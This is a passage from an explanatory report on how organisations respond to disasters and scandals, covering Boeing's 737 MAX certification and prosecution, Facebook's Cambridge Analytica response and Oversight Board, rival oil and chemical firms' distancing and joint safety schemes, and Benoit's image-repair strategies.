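Giving the certification work to FAA engineers would have removed worries about bonuses and promotions at Boeing, but it would not have fixed weak rules or deferential managers at the FAA. The FAA's own guidance permitted the assumptions about pilots, and a draft review its staff wrote after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency did not have a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019. The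 House committee also describes FAA managers overruling their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on other matters.

The main argument for keeping delegation is expertise. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post supporting the system on the travel blog View from the Wing, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. Boeing's engineers also know their own designs far better than an outsider could. An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation made a similar case in January 2020, judging the system sound and recommending that it be improved rather than replaced.

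These are good reasons to let a manufacturer's staff do most of the routine checking. They are weaker reasons to let those staff check a new system that can move the flight controls by itself, particularly when its safety depends on guesses about how pilots will react. An aircraft has few such systems, so a small agency could examine them closely.

### Blaming two technical pilots

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the terms and paid about $2.5 billion. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for victims' families.

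The crime in this agreement was much narrower than the failures the House committee had described. Two technical pilots, Boeing employees who advised on manuals and training, had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The prosecutors stated that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. The government had thus also adopted something close to rogue-actor framing.

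Mark Forkner was the more senior of the two. In March 2016 he asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November he discovered in a simulator that MCAS now operated at low speeds, and he told his colleague in a message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The evidence against him was that he already knew about this change in January 2017, when he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its report on training as well.

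His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. Prosecutors never charged the other pilot.

An acquittal means only that the jury was not sure of his guilt. Even so, it is hard to see why the case centred on two advisers who hadn't designed MCAS, rated its hazards or chosen to make it rely on one sensor. Avoiding simulator training was also a goal of the whole MAX programme, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training.

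### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The agency must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating approval of a critical new design feature. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and the act protects their employees who report safety problems.

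These rules deal directly with what went wrong with MCAS. How well they work depends on the FAA, and on Boeing's managers not interfering with the authorised employees. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs.

Congress also softened one of the act's requirements. The act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after the end of 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, which would have affected two unfinished versions of the MAX. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer with the same cockpit across the whole family, and Congress lifted the deadline just before it took effect. In return, Boeing had to add a further check on angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence a false stick shaker.

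### The door plug and the end of the prosecution

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, known as a door plug, fills an opening for an optional exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for a repair and closed it without putting back four bolts, and nobody had recorded the job. The NTSB concluded in 2025 that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that poor FAA supervision had contributed.

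In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. He objected to its diversity provisions for choosing an independent monitor and to the small role it left for the court. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea. The new agreement in May 2025 required $444.5 million more for the families, a fine of $243.6 million and $455 million in spending on compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

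Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing. Forkner's acquittal made that a reasonable fear, though Boeing had already agreed once to plead guilty. The families disagreed about the deal. Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* that 31 families appealed, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 supported the deal.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature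 in 2023 and now ruled that it came too late. Neither Boeing nor anyone who worked there has a criminal conviction for the crashes.

### Boeing gets some of its powers back

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. Agency officials tried to restore these powers in August 2023, but the door-plug accident ended the attempt. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria and that problems in 737 inspections had been increasing.

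The next attempt was more careful, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks from 29 September 2025. The FAA (2026) reported that eight months of data showed comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates for both models on 20 July 2026. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

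Alternating weeks is a sensible way to compare two inspectors, but Boeing knew that its powers depended on the result, so the comparison can't show how its staff will behave once the attention fades. There was also recent reason for concern, because in September 2025, the month the trial began, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. Among other things, the agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company's certification unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member believed it did not meet the standards.

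The final certificate may matter less than the argument over it suggests. FAA inspectors were issuing every MAX certificate when the Alaska Airlines aircraft left the factory with its bolts missing. An inspector at the end of the production line can't easily see bolts behind a cabin wall, whether they work for the FAA or Boeing. The 2026 change gave Boeing no new power to approve designs, so the FAA would still need to question Boeing's assumptions about pilots in any future version of MCAS, years before anyone certifies a finished aircraft.

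## How did Facebook answer the Cambridge Analytica scandal?

Facebook first responded, in March 2018, by saying that an outside developer had broken its rules. He had, but the same rules had let him collect data on tens of millions of people who never used his app. In 2019 Facebook accepted a $5 billion penalty and a long list of privacy requirements from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. It also created an Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on individual posts but has no power over how it handles people's data.

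### How the data left Facebook

From 2008, Facebook let outside developers build apps that connected to its users' accounts. Someone who installed an app could give the developer access to their own data and some of their friends' data, even if the friends hadn't installed or approved anything. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), a report by the UK's data protection regulator, an app could collect a friend's birthday, tagged photographs and liked pages unless the friend had changed their privacy settings.

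Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this access, but the FTC (2019) found that the company separately told developers that existing apps could keep it for another year. Cambridge Analytica wanted the data for American election campaigns but had no app, so it needed someone who had one. It first approached David Stillwell, a Cambridge University academic whose personality quiz had gathered a large set of Facebook data for research. He refused because of data protection concerns. In May 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, another academic with links to Cambridge, offered to do the work with his own app.

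Cambridge Analytica's staff helped Kogan set up a company, and he gave the app new terms and eventually a new name, "thisisyourdigitallife". A survey firm paid people less than a dollar each to log in and take a personality test. Kogan's company used the answers and the pages people had liked to predict the personalities of the test-takers and their friends. He and Cambridge Analytica then matched the scores to American voter records, according to the FTC.

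Facebook said about 270,000 people had installed the app, while the ICO put the number at up to 320,000. Facebook estimated that the app had accessed the data of up to 87 million people. On average, each installer exposed roughly 300 people, and more than 99% of those affected had never used the app. Cambridge Analytica received only part of this data, including personality scores for about 30 million Americans.

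### The developer who "lied to us"

Facebook gave its account on 16 March 2018, the day before newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's description of the scheme. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, deputy general counsel Paul Grewal (2018) wrote that Kogan "lied to us" and had broken Facebook's policy by passing the data on. The next morning he added that it was "completely false" to call this a data breach, because nobody had hacked anything and "everyone involved gave their consent".

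This is rogue-actor framing, but Grewal also conceded that Kogan had obtained the data "in a legitimate way", through the channels open to every developer at the time. So according to Facebook's account, Kogan did nothing wrong until he passed the data on.

Kogan deserved some of the blame. Facebook's policy allowed developers to use the data only to improve people's experience of their apps, not for commercial purposes. People were also told that the app would not download their names or other identifying information, which the FTC alleged was false. Stillwell, a comparable academic with a comparable app, said no, which is unusually good evidence that Kogan could have refused too. Kogan told the BBC that Facebook and Cambridge Analytica were using him as a scapegoat, which may also be true.

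Facebook was also right that nobody had broken into its systems. The Guardian decided to call the incident a data breach anyway, according to IAPP's *Rounding up the fallout from Facebook Cambridge Analytica*. The label matters because a breach suggests failed security, and most American states require companies to tell people about breaches. But the absence of a hack isn't much of a defence, because Kogan didn't need to get past Facebook's security and could get the data just by asking for it.

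The claim about consent is the weakest part of Facebook's account. The friends had consented only in the sense that they hadn't changed a setting, and the FTC alleged that many of them couldn't reasonably have known about it. Someone could choose the most restrictive sharing options on the main privacy page and still expose their data to friends' apps, unless they also found a separate page for apps and opted out there. In 2012 Facebook briefly explained this on the main page, then removed the explanation. Even the people who installed the app had agreed to do so after a false promise about their names.

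The FTC alleged that Facebook hardly tried to monitor its millions of outside developers, though no company could watch that many closely. According to the complaint, Facebook let developers in once they agreed to its terms, without screening them or their apps, and often based enforcement on whether it was making money from the developer. In April 2018 Senator Richard Blumenthal showed Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, terms for Kogan's app that claimed a right to sell the data, and Zuckerberg said he had not seen them before.

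The ICO also found that Facebook had failed to make suitable checks on apps and developers. According to *The long arm of data privacy*, a summary of the case by the law firm Edwin Coe, the app's breach of Facebook's rules was irrelevant to the penalty because Facebook had not done enough to find out whether apps followed them. This seems right, since rules that a company doesn't check are useful mainly for assigning blame afterwards.

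### What Facebook knew in 2015

Facebook learned about Kogan from a newspaper report in December 2015, more than two years before it suspended him. It removed his app, and demanded and received written confirmation from everyone involved that they had destroyed the data. When the ICO investigated in 2018, Cambridge Analytica's employees said they had made some effort to delete the data, but that models built from it might have survived.

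Facebook was careless to believe the confirmations without checking them, especially as it thought it had already been lied to once. Its statements to investors and reporters are harder to excuse. According to *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), an announcement by the SEC, the American securities regulator, Facebook kept warning investors that someone "may" misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. It also told reporters who were investigating Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Facebook paid the $100 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

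Grewal's post also presented the problem as largely solved, because Facebook had changed its rules in 2014 so that each person decided what to share about themselves. The FTC later alleged that some apps kept receiving friends' data until at least June 2018, three months after his post.

Zuckerberg was more apologetic. Within days he called the affair a breach of trust between Facebook and its users, and the company ran newspaper advertisements in which he apologized for not doing more at the time. The advertisements still opened by mentioning a quiz app that a university researcher had built.

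### The penalty and the order

The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum under the old British law. Facebook appealed, and its lawyer argued that the regulator had found no evidence that Kogan had shared British users' data with Cambridge Analytica, according to TBI Vision's *Facebook appeals Cambridge Analytica fine by UK watchdog*. This was a fair point about harm, but the ICO's case was that Facebook had exposed at least a million British users to misuse of their data. A year later Facebook paid without admitting liability. The ICO had also wanted to fine Cambridge Analytica, but it had collapsed in May 2018.

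The FTC's $5 billion penalty in July 2019 was 10,000 times larger in nominal terms. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence. But Facebook had promised in a 2012 settlement not to mislead people about their privacy, and the FTC accused it of breaking that promise. The penalty was almost 20 times the previous record for a privacy case anywhere, and about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, or roughly a month's sales.

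The new order lasts 20 years. Some of its terms directly address the Kogan affair. Facebook must remove developers who won't certify that they follow its policies or can't justify the data they want. It must also review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users.

Other terms assign responsibility inside the company. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg can't dismiss its members by himself. He must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and he could face personal penalties if a certification is false. An outside assessor must do its own testing rather than rely on what managers say. This is a considerable improvement on 2015, when Facebook only collected signed promises from developers.

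Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it protected executives and left in place the financial incentives that had led Facebook to collect and share so much data. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had not fully complied with the order, citing gaps that the assessor had found, and proposed stricter terms. The company called the FTC's action a political stunt.

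Facebook's shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and executives in Delaware on the company's behalf. They sought about $8 billion, the cost to the company of the FTC penalty and related expenses. The two sides settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, and later disclosed the sum as $190 million, to be paid to the company. Users had separately won a $725 million settlement in 2022.

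### The Oversight Board

In November 2018 Zuckerberg proposed an independent body to hear appeals about what people could post. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, lists Cambridge Analytica as part of the background to its creation, along with hate speech in Myanmar and complaints that Facebook was removing legitimate posts. Facebook put an initial $130 million into a trust that pays for the Board, so that the company could not stop a member's salary over a ruling it disliked. The trust still depends on the company for new money.

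A user must first appeal to Meta, the name Facebook the company took in 2021. If Meta stands by its decision to remove a post or leave it up, the user can ask the Board to review that decision. Meta can also refer cases. The Board accepts very few cases, and a panel of five members usually considers each one. Meta must follow the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the Board's recommendations about wider policy, but it doesn't have to adopt them.

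The Board would not have helped the people whose data Kogan took. They had no deleted post to appeal, and the Board can't inspect an app, a privacy setting or an advertising system. The concession also cost Facebook fairly little. Facebook earned most of its $55.8 billion in 2018 from targeted advertising, which relies on personal data, whereas losing an argument about a post costs it almost nothing. The complaints about posts were real and the FTC order covered data, so it would go too far to call the Board a diversion. But the Board should get no credit for fixing the problem that Cambridge Analytica exposed.

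### What the Board has achieved

The Board received more than a million appeals in 2021, its first full year of rulings, and published 20 decisions. It overturned Meta in 14 of them. The Board looks for difficult cases, so this 70% rate doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong overall. Shortlisting a case can also lead Meta to concede that its original decision was a mistake, as it did in 51 of the 130 cases the Board shortlisted that year.

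In its best-known ruling, in May 2021, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol but rejected its indefinite length. Facebook then set a two-year suspension and let him return in 2023.

The recommendations probably matter more, since they can affect everyone who uses the platforms. In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board counted 317 of them since 2021. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* gives 75% as the share that Meta has "implemented", but the Board's similar figure, 74%, also includes recommendations still in progress and ones that Meta says describe work it already does.

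In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta lists 21 of 89 recommendations (24%) as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and 2 as having no further updates. These 89 are probably not typical of all 326 that Meta had answered by then, since many of the older ones would have dropped off the list. Still, the gap between 74% and 24% is a reason to ask what "implemented" includes.

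Some changes are easy to see, such as Meta's labelling of content that people had made or altered with AI. Meta also became more specific when telling users that it had removed a post after a government complaint. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. These changes are useful, but the figures come from Meta and measure how often it notified people, not how often it was right to remove their posts.

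The law professor Kate Klonick, who watched Facebook design the Board from the inside, saw it as a serious attempt to give users a fair process and a say in the rules, but recognised that its authority depended on Facebook's willingness to cooperate. Evelyn Douek, another legal scholar, thought early on that the Board could usefully force Facebook to give public reasons. She later argued that reviewing posts one by one, as a court would, is a poor way to supervise a system that makes millions of decisions, and that outsiders should examine how companies design those systems.

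In September 2020 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who had helped to break the Cambridge Analytica story, launched a rival group of academics and campaigners called the Real Facebook Oversight Board. It complained that the official Board was too slow and too limited to act on the approaching American election. The complaint was accurate, because the Board had not yet heard a case and users could at first appeal only about posts that Facebook had removed.

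Douek's objection has held up better, because it applies however quickly the Board works. Five years on, Platformer wrote in *Oversight Board* that "few are satisfied with the result". The Board has admitted to frustrations and urged other platforms to accept independent oversight too. It remains unusual among large social networks and covers only one company, so it is not really a self-regulatory organisation.

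### The Board since 2025

In January 2025 Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations. Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), the company gave no examples of overreach or data on error rates.

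The Board criticised the changes as hasty that April, three months after they took effect, and made 17 recommendations. It can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, but it had no power to delay the largest change to the company's content rules in years.

The Oversight Board's funding also became less certain. Social Media Today, citing Platformer, reported that Meta had considered dropping the Board. Then in May 2026 Meta agreed to add $13 million to the trust, enough to secure the Board's work through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The new sum is less than half of one year's funding at that rate, so the Board may have to shrink unless the trust has reserves.

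The Oversight Board's remit has since grown a little. Meta asked it for advice on extending the user-written notes to other countries and, for the first time, let it review how the company disables whole accounts. In June 2026 the Board raised "due process concerns" about those bans, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing an account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election there. Meta blamed technical glitches, Combs (2026) reported in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*. The Board replied that Meta's own systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error.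 After problems with Brazil's 2022 election, the Board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performs, but four years after that vote Meta still had not done so.

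## What do rival companies do when one of them causes a disaster?

Rivals usually distance themselves from the firm responsible, and sometimes they also work together to repair the industry's reputation. In June 2010, while BP's well was still leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, the heads of other oil companies told Congress that they would not have drilled the well the way BP did. A month later, four of BP's largest competitors set up a joint company to contain future leaks. These two responses are compatible because they protect against different losses.

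### Why one firm's accident hurts the others

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of the American chemical industry, Barnett and King (2008) compare an industry's reputation commons to a shared fishery, which each boat has a reason to overfish. A firm that skimps on safety keeps all the savings, while its competitors suffer part of the harm from any accident.

A disaster at one company can hurt its rivals through customers, governments or insurers. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of every kind of salad. The US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps, because it could not work out which firms had filled them. After Bhopal, insurers grew wary of anything involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. An Amoco executive complained after the Exxon Valdez spill that "we were doing fine until Exxon spilled all that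 oil".

A rival can also gain from a disaster, since customers who abandon one firm may buy from another, but this isn't guaranteed. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall.

### Distancing or joining

To use invented figures, suppose a company expects a rival's accident to cost it $100 million in lost sales and new regulation. It could spend $5 million telling people that it works differently from the rival. If they believe it, it saves $50 million, for a net gain of $45 million, but it still loses the other $50 million to rules that will apply to every firm, however careful. Or it could join an industry safety scheme, which costs $20 million and saves $40 million, for a net gain of $20 million.

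Distancing is better only if the chance of being believed is above 50%. The expected gain is $35 million at an 80% chance (80% of $50 million, minus the $5 million cost), but only $5 million at 20%.

So a rival is better off distancing itself when outsiders can check that it is different and can punish companies individually, for example by shopping elsewhere, and better off joining the scheme when they can't or when the main threat is a law that covers every company. But if the other firms would set up the scheme anyway, the rival could stay out, save the $40 million and still benefit, which is the free-rider problem. A company can also do both, though it is awkward to call an accident an exception while preparing for another.

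### Measuring the spillover

Economists usually measure spillover with an event study, which estimates how far some piece of news moved a share price. They first use earlier trading to work out how the share normally moves with the market, and then subtract the return they would have expected from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here, a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. If a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.2%. If the share falls by 0.8% instead, the abnormal return is −2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days. It includes every cost investors expect from the news, so it can't separate the effect of a damaged reputation from that of, say, stricter regulation that would have come anyway.

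In a 1983 event study of Three Mile Island, Hill and Schneeweis found that a portfolio of all electric utilities lost market value after the accident. In another event study that year, Bowen, Castanias and Daley also found losses well beyond the plant's owner, and utilities with nuclear plants did worse than those without. Investors therefore made some distinctions between utilities, but based on technology rather than how well each company ran its reactors.

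Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that shares in other chemical companies fell after the Bhopal leak, but less for companies that had already published more about their environmental risks and spending. They suggested that investors took this disclosure as a sign that a company was ready for stricter rules. If so, companies can limit the damage from a rival's disaster by disclosing more beforehand. But companies that disclose more may also be better run in other ways, which could explain the smaller falls.

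Barnett and King studied smaller accidents over a longer period. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal, accidents that injured nobody, and cases where other company news could have moved the share price, which left 92 accidents. For each accident, they calculated the five-day cumulative abnormal return of other firms with chemical operations, from a sample of 735 firms.

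The companies that had the accidents lost about 1% of their value on average. Before Bhopal, an average accident also cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. That loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of 1989. It was negligible from 1990, when the industry's main trade association made its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership.

This fits the theory that Bhopal made the shared reputation more fragile and that the industry's scheme then repaired it. Barnett and King also tested whether people had gradually forgotten about Bhopal by adding the time since the leak to their model, but it explained little. They found that the improvement came from accidents at the trade association's member firms. Before the programme, these accidents had hurt other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents elsewhere; afterwards,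 they hurt them about 0.3 points less.

Joining protected a firm's competitors, including those that had not joined, from the firm's own accidents, but gave the firm no extra protection when another company had one. That makes it puzzling that anyone joined, and Barnett and King don't claim to know why. One possibility they mention is that large chemical companies, which buy from many smaller ones, could press their suppliers to take part.

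The rise in spillovers after Bhopal is less certain than the fall. Only about 4% of the observations come from before the leak, which probably means a handful of accidents. The full data set has 30,751 observations, but each accident contributes hundreds of them, and share prices that react to the same news are not independent evidence. The study also doesn't show why spillovers fell. Barnett and King suspect that plant tours and better communication reassured people, but they did not measure either. Nor does the fall in spillovers show whether the programme made plants safer.

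Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) instead examines what customers did after Volkswagen's emissions scandal. It estimates that the scandal cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart several billion dollars in American sales. Some drivers switched from Volkswagen to these brands, but the brands lost more sales than they gained because the scandal damaged the reputation of German cars in general.

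### "We would not have drilled the well the way they did"

On 15 June 2010, eight weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American business sat beside the president of BP America at a congressional hearing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010), they first listened to nearly 90 minutes of criticism from Democrats.

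Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil called the accident "a dramatic departure from the industry norm" and described what his company would have done differently (transcript in House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2013). BP had run a single string of steel pipe from the top of the well to the bottom. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, said a BP review had recommended against this because a seal at the top would be the only barrier to rising gas if the cement failed. Tillerson said ExxonMobil would have used a separate liner, a different cement and a lock on the seal, and would have tested the cement before removing the heavy drilling fluid that held back the oil and gas.

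John Watson of Chevron agreed that his company would not have used the single string, and Marvin Odum of Shell said much the same about the well's design. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips was more cautious and said his company was not in a position to know what had gone wrong. Joe Barton, the senior Republican on the committee, compared the criticism of BP to a radio phone-in after a football defeat, when every caller claims to know better than the coach. The rivals had some benefit of hindsight, but they were criticising choices that a competent engineer could have questioned before the explosion.

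BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, took the opposite position two days later. He told Congress that the single string was "not an unusual design in the Gulf" and that many wells had the same casing and cement procedures, according to Scientific American's *Congress Hammers BP CEO for Dodging Deepwater Spill Responsibility*. Waxman used the rivals' testimony to dispute this.

The rivals did much worse on their plans for dealing with a spill. One contractor had written the plans for all five companies, and Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, said they were 90% identical. Three of the rivals' plans, like BP's, mentioned protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. Two gave a phone number for an expert who had died in 2005. Tillerson agreed that both errors were embarrassing.

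Tillerson had a better answer about why the companies' spill plans were similar. Oil companies share boats, booms and skimmers, so their plans should call on the same equipment, and he thought there should be one plan for everybody. This is reasonable, but it undermines any claim that ExxonMobil was better prepared than BP. ExxonMobil's plan covered a worst case of 166,000 barrels a day, while BP was struggling with a leak that legislators put at about 40,000. Under questioning from Bart Stupak, Tillerson conceded that when such spills happen, "we are not well equipped to deal with them", but he insisted that ExxonMobil's procedures would prevent one.

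The rivals could credibly argue that they drilled more carefully, but they had almost no case that they could clean up a spill better. Even the credible argument didn't protect them, because the government had already halted deepwater drilling by every company. Tillerson put the cost of a typical deepwater operation at about $1 million a day.

### A single incident and a joint company

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby group, which also writes many of its technical standards, made the distancing argument for the whole industry. Snow (2011) reported in *Panel* that in January 2011 the API's president, Jack Gerard, called the accident a wake-up call but said the public generally saw it as an isolated incident in an area where companies had safely drilled 42,000 other wells. A week later, when President Obama's commission on the spill criticised the whole industry's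 safety culture, the API replied that a single incident should not cast doubt on everyone. An API director said the criticism did "a great disservice" to the industry's workers, Morrison reported in *Blame to go around*.

The commission concluded that the causes were systemic and could well recur. Its co-chairman William Reilly said he had considered whether BP alone had blundered, since several oil companies had exemplary records. He rejected that explanation because Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which cemented the well, had also failed, and both worked for oil companies in almost every ocean. A rival that avoided BP's well design could therefore still hire the same contractors.

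Gerard's 42,000 wells show that blowouts on this scale are rare, but smaller failures were common. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, counted 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well, about one every two months. It also found that offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The death rates are weaker evidence about blowouts, because most offshore deaths have other causes.

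The rivals' other response, the Marine Well Containment Company, dealt with the weakness Tillerson had admitted. Its four founders committed $1 billion to build equipment that could start moving within 24 hours, work at depths of up to 10,000 feet and collect up to 100,000 barrels a day. BP later said it would join. Other oil companies could pay for access without becoming members.

The owners can refuse to lend equipment to a company that hasn't paid, which makes the free-rider problem easier to manage, whereas a better reputation benefits every company in the industry whether it pays or not. The founders also didn't have to admit that anything was wrong with their own drilling, because even a careful company might want insurance against a blowout.

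The commission thought the venture promising but limited. The system could handle another Deepwater Horizon, but not a repeat of the 1979 Ixtoc blowout in Mexican waters, when the rig collapsed on top of the well. Companies could already drill in water too deep for it. The commission also worried that the money would dry up, as it had at the Marine Spill Response Corporation, an earlier joint venture that the industry set up after the Exxon Valdez. A competing system from the contractor Helix had less capacity but cost less, and it attracted many smaller oil producers. (The industry later created a Center for Offshore Safety as well.)

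### Was BP really worse?

Distancing is fair if the firm responsible really was more dangerous than its rivals, and BP's record gave them good grounds for saying so:

- In 2000, its Grangemouth complex in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam pipe and a fire within two weeks.
- In 2003, a gas line ruptured on its Forties Alpha platform in the North Sea. The gas did not ignite, and BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode.
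- In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170.
- In 2006, its pipelines at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska, leaked about 212,000 gallons of oil, after poor maintenance and inspection.

Investigators kept finding similar faults at BP. The company paid close attention to slips and other minor injuries but too little to the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. Its chief executive had promised to learn from Grangemouth, but a panel that reviewed BP's safety after Texas City found that BP had missed the chance to make lasting changes across the company.

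BP's record is less damning in offshore drilling in the Gulf, where the commission called its recent safety performance "reportedly excellent". The commission's list of 79 well-control accidents names BP five times, Chevron four times, Shell once, and ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips not at all. These counts don't account for how much each company drilled, and BP had become the leading operator in the Gulf. The counts fit ExxonMobil's claim to be different better than they fit Chevron's.

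ExxonMobil had also changed after its own disaster. Tillerson called the Exxon Valdez spill the low point in the company's history and said it led to a strict safety system for both employees and contractors. Much of the evidence for the improvement comes from the company itself, but its specific criticisms of BP's well make the claim more believable.

A law that makes stricter practices compulsory should cost little for a company that already follows them and more for its careless competitors, so that company should be willing to support it. Watson offered some support by telling Congress that Chevron would accept any new standard. Shell had voluntarily adopted in America the formal safety assessments that Britain requires for each rig, and it urged the rest of the industry to do the same. But for years the API, to which all five companies belonged, had opposed a rule requiring every offshore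 operator to have a complete safety-management system. When a congressman asked at the hearing whether the companies would now support that rule, Tillerson said he would have to look at the details. The government adopted the rule that autumn.

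## Do companies' counter-frames persuade the public?

Companies' counter-frames probably do persuade the public, but only a little. In experiments, a company's reputation depends much more on how much responsibility people think it bears for what happened than on how it responds. The best field study concerns BP, whose environmental advertising reduced the fall in its petrol prices after the Deepwater Horizon spill. But those advertisements ran years before the spill, so the study is stronger evidence about goodwill built up beforehand than about explanations offered afterwards.

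### What a company can say

Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, argues that an accusation threatens a company's image only if people believe that the company was responsible for an act and that the act was offensive. These beliefs matter even if they are wrong. A company can challenge the first belief by denying or evading responsibility, and address the second by making the act seem less offensive or promising to put it right. An apology, which Benoit calls "mortification", asks for forgiveness instead.

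| Strategy | Versions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Deny the act or the harm; shift the blame | Exxon's chairman blamed Alaskan officials and the Coast Guard for delaying the Valdez clean-up |
| Evading responsibility | Plead provocation, lack of information or control, an accident, or good intentions | Sears, accused of car-repair fraud, called the mistakes "inadvertent" |
| Reducing offensiveness | Mention good qualities (bolstering); play down the harm; compare it with something worse; appeal to a higher purpose; attack the accuser; pay compensation | An Exxon official spoke of 300 dead birds on a day when Alaska collected tens of thousands |
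| Corrective action | Repair the damage; prevent a repeat | AT&T promised to spend billions on reliability after a telephone breakdown in New York |
| Apology | Confess and ask for forgiveness | AT&T's chairman apologised to everyone the breakdown had affected |

Benoit advises a company that is at fault to admit it immediately, though he recognises that this may invite lawsuits. He expects only limited results from any strategy for restoring a company's image. Exxon's chairman claimed that the company had moved "swiftly and competently" to limit the damage from the Valdez spill, but newspapers reported otherwise, and the claim may have made people doubt everything else Exxon said. Benoit thinks Exxon could have done little to restore its image except wait for customers to forget.

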